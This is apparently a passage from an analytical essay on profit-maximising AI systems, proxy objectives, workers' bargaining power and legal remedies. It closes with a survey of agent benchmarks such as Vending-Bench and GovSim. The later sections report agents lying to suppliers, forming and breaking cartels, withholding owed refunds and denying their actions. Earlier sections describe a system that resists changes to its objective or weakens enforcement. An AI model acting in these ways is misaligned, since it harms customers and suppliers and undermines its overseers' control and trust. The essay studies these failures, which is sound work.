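The theorem does not fit the warehouse perfectly, though. Because C rises with every attribute, the model implies that if 960 units and 30 minutes of rest are possible, then 960 units and no rest must be possible too. In fact, the packers pack only 900 units without rest. In the proof, the robot can always raise its score by taking a little of the omitted attribute. That works while the system is cutting rest from 60 minutes to 30, but further cuts lower output. So the first theorem is too pessimistic about anything that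 helps to produce what the proxy counts, because such things fall only to their most productive level. It applies in full to what the proxy doesn't need, such as clean air in a town where the company has neither staff nor customers.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. Under the first, the system must leave unchanged every attribute that its designers omitted from the proxy. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. The system could reorganise the shelves to ship more boxes, but it couldn't do so by shortening breaks or making the air dirtier. This is difficult because the designers omitted attributes they couldn't list or measure, and a system can't easily hold constant what nobody has described to it. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by limiting the system's overall effect on the world, but Zhuang and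 Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. On its own, this achieves little. A badly behaved robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score before anyone reacted, so if people want to be safe against the worst case, they should switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of anything than it needs to. They then tell the designers which attributes to include. For each one, they should calculate:

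(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's *sensitivity* is how much utility people gain when a little more of the shared resources is spent on it. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy are certain to make people better off. On the recommendation site, sensitivity is highest for whatever is scarcest, so the designers were right to begin with revenue and engagement, which were scarcest at first. But they should have changed the proxy once those were no longer scarcer than the other attributes.

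Combining the remedies works best. At each step, people name the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one against the other while holding the rest constant. On the site, it would first trade revenue against diversity, and then engagement against wellbeing. Those two rounds would raise the total from 18.6 to almost 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating the process leads to the best possible state, provided that each extra unit of a good adds no more value than the one before and takes at least as many resources to provide.

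For the warehouse, this would mean that every few months the company checked what its staff and neighbours were most short of and rewrote the objective to match. The company would need to ask them, because sensitivities depend on what people want, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the directors will estimate the packers' needs correctly. The system would also have to change things slowly enough for people to notice the damage, which may take ten years to show in a packer's back.

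Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not make it harder for people to change its objective. The warehouse system is unlikely to meet that condition if it has any influence over the directors, because it has an incentive to keep its current objective.

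## Whether good treatment lasts when people lose their bargaining power

A company will ask its packers what they lack, and change its objective to match, only if it has a reason to care about the answer. The packers can give it a reason while it needs their help. The earlier example of the promise about quotas shows how much robots weaken that reason.

In that example, honesty earned the company 3 a round, while cheating earned it 5 once and then 1 in every later round, without the packers' help. If d stands for that last figure, keeping the promise pays when the discount factor is at least:

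δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − d)

The number d measures how well the company manages without the packers, so it rises as the robots improve:

| Earnings per round without the packers' help (d) | Discount factor needed to keep the promise |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | no value below 1 is enough |

A system with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its promise until d reaches about 2.78. By then the packers' help adds only 0.22 a round, down from 2 at the start. Good treatment can therefore survive most of the automation and then end abruptly. Packers who had seen the company keep its promise each time it added robots might wrongly conclude that it always would.

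Small promises last longer than large ones. Suppose d is 2.8 and the company has promised only a monthly meeting about the rota, which it could cancel to earn 3.1. It then has reason to keep the promise if its discount factor is at least (3.1 − 3)/(3.1 − 2.8), or only about 0.33. As the packers become less useful, the company has reason to offer them smaller promises, until at d = 3 it has no reason to keep any promise that costs it something.

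### When the robots have a delivery date

The promise can fail before the robots arrive. If everyone knows that the robots will take over after ten rounds, and that the company will then earn 3 with or without the packers, the bargain unravels from the last round back to the first, as it does when a site has a known closing date.

More of the bargain survives if nobody knows when robots will take over. Let h be the probability, in each round, that they take over before the next. After the takeover the company earns 3 whether or not it kept its word, so only the rounds before it affect the choice, and the system multiplies its discount factor, δ, by 1 − h. With δ at 0.9 and d at 1, the promise is worth keeping as long as h is at most about 44%. With d at 2.5, the limit is about 11%.

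The packers do worst if only the system knows the date. Suppose they keep helping until it cheats them. Cheating in the ninth round would gain the system 2 immediately, but it would then earn 1 in the tenth round instead of the 5 it could have earned by waiting to cheat. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss of 4 counts as 3.6, so the system stays honest in the ninth round and cheats in the tenth. The packers would see nine honest rounds and then a broken promise when they could no longer respond. Better forecasts would help the system choose when to cheat.

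### Why states and companies serve people

People bargain with governments and industries as well as with individual employers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because they can't run without human work. A café serves its customers because they can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their labour. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

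AI that did all this work better would weaken both kinds of influence, even if it never sought power or disobeyed anyone. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. A government with automated police would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Employers may also stop training people for tasks they expect to automate, and so stop needing human workers sooner.

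Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people might keep comfortable incomes but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities even as the economy grows fast.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have done their engineers' laundry to help keep them from leaving for competitors. Drago and Laine expect such perks to end when AI can do the engineers' work. They also argue that a state that doesn't need educated workers has no incentive to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic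 Risks of AI*, explores a similar future, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as an unlikely extreme.

Being needed has never been enough by itself to secure good treatment. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, who had no safe way to withhold their work. Many states also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they don't need. Drago and Laine's account helps explain this spending, because pensioners and their working relatives can vote. It has more trouble explaining aid to people abroad who neither vote nor pay taxes in the donor country. Some of that aid serves the donor's interests, but probably not all of it. The forecast of complete neglect assumes that competition will overrule the people in human institutions who care about others.

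These scenarios also depend on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, points out that such scenarios combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while the company still earned only 2.5 without its packers, a patient system would continue to keep its promises to them.

### What oil has done to governments

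Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their income from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. If governments serve people because they need them, rentier states should on the whole serve people worse.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under one autocrat. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. That threat gave Oman's people a different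 kind of bargaining power. Drago and Laine doubt that it would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a plot early and defeat an uprising with drones. They add that a ruler who gives way to a threat can return to repression later.

Two countries are weak evidence, and larger studies have reached different conclusions. Most of them measure democracy, which is only a rough guide to how well a state treats people. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier research compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

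Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments took over oil revenues that foreign companies had previously collected. This timing supports the bargaining explanation, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government receives the revenue. Lall (2017) reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross after using statistical methods to fill in missing data.

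But *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent, 2016) found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy in up to 61 oil-producing countries between 1974 and 2008, and no robust effect after 1980 either. The method relies on changes within each country, so for the most widely used measure the study had to leave out nine countries whose score never changed, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar. This exclusion is statistically reasonable, but an oil monarchy that stays the same while much of the world becomes more democratic is one of the outcomes the oil curse theory predicts. The paper also cites Ahmadov's review of 29 studies, which found a small negative effect overall, a larger one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America. One proposed reason for the Latin American result is that oil money made the rich there less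 afraid that an elected government would tax them heavily.

The most relevant evidence comes from countries where the oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries for ten years before and twenty years after their production peaked. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and by about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, as we would expect if rulers needed their citizens again.

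Andersen and his co-authors are cautious about cause and effect, since something else might have happened around the same time as each peak. Together, the studies suggest that a government's dependence on its people has mattered since about 1980, but that its effect is modest and varies a great deal with local politics. AI could have a larger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and its rulers know that the oil will run out.

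### Whether trade would protect people

People whom nobody needs might still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, hope that trade could keep the peace between people and AI systems with goals of their own. They would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. (The warehouse system is itself the company's property, so it would first have to become an independent party.)

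In the model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000, and its victim gets 0. If both attack, they get 1,000 each, and if neither does, they get 3,000 each. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack. Enforceable contracts let the two sides make a long series of small deals instead, each worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a one-sided attack.

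Discounting could defeat Salib and Goldstein's argument. They leave it out, suggesting that including it would generally just mean more deals. With a discount factor of δ per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9, the series is worth only 30. If the two sides make one deal a day, 0.9994 per deal is about 0.80 per year, which a fairly patient system would meet. The argument can therefore work if deals are frequent or valuable enough. Like the packers' promise, it also requires that nobody knows when the series will end. Even then, each side keeps the peace only if it expects the other to.

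Grace (2023) disputes the well-known argument that AI won't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so she thinks a colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria or the inside of a pipe for $5 worth of sugar. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle won't arise. But Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that we can't. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. That offer has some value, but no more than it would cost to remove the creature by force.

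Salib and Goldstein put more weight on comparative advantage, which doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI with better uses for its time, or its computer chips, might hire people for the same reason.

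A company might keep employing people because of their comparative advantage but not pay them much. Suppose a robot packs twice as fast as a person and needs an hour of computing for each hour of packing. If the company could earn $60 from that hour of computing elsewhere, an hour of a packer's time is worth up to $30 to it. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of computing earned only 50 cents, the packer's hour would be worth at most 25 cents, or $2 for an eight-hour day. The packer would still have a comparative advantage, and both sides would gain from a deal at $1.90 a day. Comparative advantage means that both sides benefit from trade, but it doesn't determine how they divide the benefits, as an article on Econlib observes.

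It also doesn't guarantee that the packer can eat. Suppose the land that feeds the packer would earn $5 a day as a solar farm. The packer's labour saves the company $2 a day, so a company that owned the land would be $3 a day better off covering it with panels. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips has reason to employ people. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They think a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but people would have to survive until it did.

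A worker who owned the land would be much safer, because the company would have to pay $5 a day to use it. With wages, the worker would have $7 a day, enough to buy food at those prices. But the theory of comparative advantage only compares trading with being left alone. The company could still gain more by taking the land, so the worker also needs a court that will prevent this.

### Making harm expensive

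Law can replace some of the bargaining power that people lose, because it can make a company pay for harming people it doesn't need. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between an AI that does what its operator wants and one that also takes account of everyone else it affects. The warehouse system could do exactly what the company wants while poisoning the town. The company and the town want different things, so better engineering won't resolve the conflict. Korinek and Balwit instead propose using social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves.

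A tax on harm is the simplest way to change the system's calculation. Suppose old diesel lorries save the company $80,000 a year but do $200,000 of damage to townspeople's health. If the company must pay a tax equal to the damage, cleaner lorries become the cheaper choice, and the system buys them. This works even if the townspeople don't work for the company and could never strike against it. But somebody has to measure the fumes, and the system will have no reason to reduce pollutants the tax doesn't cover.

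Liability makes a company compensate people after it has hurt them, so nobody has to set a price on the harm in advance. It works badly for injuries that develop slowly. If a packer's back fails in ten years and the claim is worth $100,000, a system with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values that claim at about $35,000 today. If the packer has an even chance of proving that the warehouse caused the injury, the figure falls to about $17,000. By that calculation, a $20,000 hoist that would prevent the injury isn't worth buying unless it also raises output.

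A fine has to be large enough to make up for the cases that nobody detects. If breaking a safety rule gains the company $50,000 and the fine is $400,000, the system compares the gain with the expected fine, where p is the probability of getting caught:

50,000 > p × 400,000

Breaking the rule pays whenever p is below 12.5%. A fine of $1 million would lower that figure to 5%. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a subsidiary with assets of $300,000 runs the site, it can lose at most $300,000, so breaking the rule pays whenever p is below about 17%. Salib and Goldstein describe an extreme case of the same problem. An AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

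A system that obeys the law because of fines also has a reason to weaken enforcement. Suppose it has ten chances a year to break a rule, and each breach would gain it $50,000 but bring a $400,000 fine if detected. If inspectors detect 20% of breaches, the expected fine is $80,000 per breach, so the system obeys. If they detected only 5%, the expected fine would be $20,000, and ten breaches would bring in a net $300,000. The system would therefore pay up to $300,000 a year to reduce detection from 20% to 5%, for example by keeping vaguer records, predicting inspections or lobbying to cut the inspectors' budget. It gains only if detection falls far enough to make breaches profitable, so a reduction to 15%, where the expected fine is still $60,000, would be worth nothing to it.

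Companies run by people do this too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Automation could make it easier, since warehouses without packers have fewer witnesses, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to upset them. Contracts can't solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein note that no party can credibly promise not to capture the courts, because nobody could enforce the promise after the courts were captured.

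### Hard limits and unwritten terms

A narrow optimiser treats a legal ban as just another cost. If the law forbids employers to cancel a shift at less than two weeks' notice, the system will compare the expected fine with the money it would save by cancelling. The ban becomes a hard limit only if the designers build it into the system. The system then won't cancel a shift late, however much money that would save and however small the chance of getting caught. The limit would also protect packers who had nothing left to offer, which no promise in the repeated game could do.

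The limit would not fully protect the packers. The system could comply only on paper, as it did when it bought the cheap online safety course, or hire packers through an agency that cancels their shifts for it. Its designers could also delete the limit overnight, and if the limit is costly, the system has reason to encourage them. An inspector would need to check the software regularly and could still miss a change. But one inspection of the software might cover every warehouse in the chain, which is easier than watching every shift.

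Nobody can write a limit for every danger. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective with a contract because both leave things out. People writing a contract can't foresee every situation, covering more situations costs money, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Economists have shown that paying people for what is easy to measure may make the rest of their work worse. For example, paying mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to sell customers unnecessary repairs. The best contract may then offer a weaker incentive, such as a fixed salary for teachers instead of a bonus for test scores.

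That remedy works for teachers because they have other reasons to teach well. It wouldn't change which plan a system with a single objective chooses, because if the company halves the score for every plan, the same plan still comes first. A weaker reward for output could change the choice only if the company also put something besides net output into the objective.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more interested in how people cope with gaps in contracts. They imagine a worker whose contract pays for carrying boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks round it, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or shame. A robot given only the same written terms would knock it over. They conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult the laws and customs that fill the gaps in contracts between people. They don't think designers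 could write those customs into a system as a fixed list, because whether the vase matters may depend on whether it is sacred, or on whether the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

The warehouse system might become very good at predicting how a court would rule on a damaged vase or a sore back. But its objective doesn't include shame, so it would use the prediction only to estimate what the damage would cost, and it would spare the vase if the owner was likely to sue.

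The designers could make better use of the same skill by setting a hard limit that makes the system reject any plan it expects a fair and fully informed court to condemn, even if no real court will ever hear of it. The packers' protection would then no longer depend on detection. But the designers would have to define that imaginary court so that the system couldn't influence it, which raises the same difficulty as preventing a value learner from choosing its own teacher.

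### Bargaining before the robots arrive

Norway found oil after decades as a stable democracy with capable and largely honest officials. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The essay cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that people should secure protections before they lose their bargaining power.

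The packers could try to do so at work. If a strike would cost the company $3 million, the system will agree to any settlement that costs less, including shares in the robots, which would pay the packers an income even when nobody needed their labour. But $3 million divided among 200 packers is $15,000 each, which at a 5% return would pay $750 a year, so one well-timed strike couldn't replace their wages.

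Voters can tax a whole economy, so they could secure far more than the workers at one site could. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem to the state. Everyone would depend for an income on a government that taxed AI companies and no longer needed money from its citizens. Norway has avoided the worst of this so far, but it still needs its citizens to work, and they can still vote its government out.

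## What AI agents told to maximise profit do

The warehouse system is hypothetical, but people have put real AI agents in charge of small businesses and told them to maximise profit. These agents are all built on language models, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a planner would behave. It does show how well the dispositions they learned in training hold up when their only written objective is to make money.

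### A vending machine and $500

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI agents run businesses to find out how they behave. Its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation gives a model $500 and one year to run a vending machine. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds.

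The instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year and should do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the published score is usually the average of five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

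Refunds are a small version of the packers' safety programme. They cost money, and the objective doesn't mention the people who need them.

### The early 2026 models

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, averaged $8,018, beating the previous record of $5,478. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model negotiated well, priced well and built a good network of suppliers.

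Some of the negotiating was dishonest. According to Claude World, which summarised Andon Labs' findings, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier by saying it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". But it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also withheld refunds, and in its review of the year it listed this as a success because it had saved hundreds of dollars. Those savings are a small part of $8,018, so withholding refunds doesn't explain the record by itself.

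In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices high. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, so he had an interest in telling it that way. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes GPT-5.5 as a model that scored well without misconduct, and notes that the prices it cited to suppliers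 were real. When each model played alone, Opus 4.7 did better, averaging $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

### Reasons for staying honest

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the lying seen in earlier Claude models, though it still joined price cartels, less often than they had. It also earned less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It paid honest suppliers about twice as much and often left its vending machine mostly empty. None of these mistakes came from scruples, so the drop in earnings doesn't measure the cost of honesty.

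For the packers, the model's reasons matter more than its earnings. Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down misconduct because of the possible consequences. It called one offer to fix prices "risky and probably against the rules, so I'll skip that". On another occasion it noticed that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused for a different reason, saying that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion".

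If these statements are accurate, Opus 4.8 treated honesty as useful, while Sonnet 4.5 cared about it for its own sake, or at least followed a rule. Opus 4.8 would then stop holding back wherever it expected no punishment, as it did with the drinks. But we can't tell from a few quoted passages how often either model reasoned like this, and a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned only that a good assistant talks about integrity. A tester could find out more by assuring both models that nobody would punish collusion and seeing which still refused.

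Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, showed both attitudes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) quotes it calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the rival's prices.

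Yet Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does. If so, the model acts like Hume's sensible knave, who is generally honest but cheats when he can get away with it. A more mundane explanation is that the model's training texts condemn fraud more often and more plainly than they condemn informal price-fixing between competitors.

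In another of Andon Labs' business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose coordination. Even allowing for that, it did so more than twice as often.

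It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 colludes. In five Arena runs against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, it never accepted an offer to collude. But earlier, in May, Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "confirmed the collusion with both parties", and its opponents in that month's Arena results were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.8 wrote this during one of the May games, GPT-5.5 joined at least one cartel, unless Opus 4.8 was wrong about what its rivals had agreed to.

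### A promise worth one cent

OpenAI's next entrant, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less scrupulous about prices. Inc. Russia describes Arena games in July in which it played against Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that the sellers bought for $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 as well. Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

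Such a promise is fragile because a machine can profit by breaking it. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day from the three machines and always choose the cheapest. While all three keep the agreement, each sells 10 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $6.50 a day. If Sol cuts its price by a cent, it sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents each and makes $19.20 that day. If the others match its price the next morning and nobody cuts further, Sol then makes $6.40 a day. It has gained $12.70 and loses 10 cents a day, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. They would cancel it sooner only if the machines kept undercutting each other.

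Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also began selling goods to its rivals at a discount, on condition that they charge the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Its job was to run one vending machine, but it planned to install a second, a modest example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted. The management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on them.

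Breaking a cartel lowers prices for customers, so these betrayals hurt only the other machines. When Opus 5 played alone, it averaged a record $11,182 over five runs. It never lied to customers directly, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds that it owed them.

### Collusion refused, suppliers deceived

In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, running each model alone six times and all three together in four Arena games. This time none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time.

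All three models deceived their suppliers, however. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the reduced prices "for months", though it had dealt with that supplier for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked for a discount to $1.00. When the supplier refused, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

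GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

A planner would judge collusion and lying by the same calculation and do whichever was profitable. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion thirty times but lied freely, which looks more like the result of learned rules about particular acts than of a single aim. For people who work under such an agent, good behaviour in one respect is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. An agent that never under-recorded a packer's hours might still lie about when the site was going to close.

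### Whether the dishonesty paid

These are the average balances of eight of the models when each played alone, with what testers reported about their conduct:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | lied to suppliers, ignored refunds, joined and broke cartels |
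| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | lied to suppliers, denied refunds, joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices, accepted no collusion in five games |

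The two models with the cleanest records come first and last, so honesty doesn't determine the score. Andon Labs finds that the best performers work steadily all year and buy their stock at low prices. Lying can help them get those prices, as the $1.00 soda shows, but Astra evidently got good prices without lying. Some of the gaps between models are also too small to mean much. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margin of error on Opus 5's average is $2,094.

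Forbidding one model to lie in half of its runs and measuring how much less it earns in those runs would settle the question, but nobody has done this. Cartels can't have affected these balances, because a model playing alone has no rivals to collude with.

The simulation may also leave out most of what makes honesty profitable. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales. If a machine's reputation has no influence, a refund only loses money, and the optimist's main reason for paying it disappears. A real shop that ignored complaints might lose customers for years. The simulated year also has a known last day, so the agent has less reason to keep promises made near the end. The test is therefore harder on the optimist than real business would be, though a warehouse whose staff can't easily leave might also lose little by treating them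 badly.

### Showing agents that restraint pays

Nobody in Vending-Bench tries to persuade the agent to behave better. The closest parallel to the consultant who shows the warehouse system that welfare pays is in GovSim, an older experiment described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

In its fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes are left, the lake refills, and every agent has caught 120 tonnes after a year. If each takes 20 tonnes in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything again.

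Restraint can benefit even a selfish agent. Suppose four agents take 10 tonnes each and the fifth takes 20. The remaining 40 tonnes grow to only 80, so the group can then take only 40 tonnes a month, or 8 each, without shrinking the stock. The greedy agent has gained 10 tonnes but loses 2 in every later month. It ends up 12 tonnes worse off if eleven months remain, but 2 tonnes better off if only four remain.

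Most of the models failed, and even the best kept the resource going to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti, Jin and colleagues found that this was largely because the agents didn't work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. So they gave the agents what philosophers call universalisation, which means considering what would happen if everybody did the same. In the lake, they told the agents how much each could take before the stock began to shrink. The agents then preserved the resource significantly better.

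This supports the optimist. An agent that was ruining its own prospects stopped when somebody explained the consequences. The explanation improved the agent's forecast without requiring a change to its goal. A warehouse system might likewise restore the longer breaks once it received the error figures.

But the prompt may have reminded the agents to be fair as well as informing them about the fish, because "What if everybody did that?" is one of the most familiar moral questions in the texts that language models learn from. To separate the two effects, a tester could tell an agent that it will leave the lake next month and can safely take everything. If it still took only its 10 tonnes, better information about its own interests could not explain its restraint. GovSim's agents never faced a choice this stark, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would hold back once restraint stopped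 benefiting them.

The models are also more than two years old, and today's have much better foresight. That should help in the lake, where restraint serves the agent itself, but it may do harm where restraint goes against the agent's interests. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public-goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared out equally. If there are four players and the pot grows by 60%, each dollar paid in becomes $1.60, and each player gets 40 cents of it. The group gains, but the player who paid in the dollar loses 60 cents. Some ordinary language models kept up high levels of cooperation, while models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, struggled to cooperate.

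It also matters whose interests the agent serves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) found that, in four simulated settings with shared resources, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everybody. This fits Korinek and Balwit's worry about AI that serves only its operator. The town that shares its electricity and air with the warehouse would presumably do better with an agent that served both, but the town and the company would then have to agree on what that agent should do.

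### Agents that face laws and penalties

*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a society in which a language model plays a company that sets wages, working hours and safety spending to maximise its capital. This is closer to the warehouse case because the agent's decisions affect workers. Vulnerable people had better protection when the legal system worked properly, when it was transparent, and when lawmakers could adapt the rules.

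One would expect the last condition if the company looks for ways round each law, as the warehouse system did with the cheap online safety course. But an experiment of this kind probably makes the law look more effective than it is, because a simulated company can't lobby a real parliament.

In *MemeEconomy* (November 2026), by contrast, penalties did not deter harm, but the ethical agents finished higher overall. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that decency and success go together. The failure of penalties would be strange in a narrow optimiser, but language-model agents may not reliably weigh fines against gains. If so, a fine large enough to deter an optimiser might not deter them, and the company would have to block the harmful act outright.

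### What the agents think is going on

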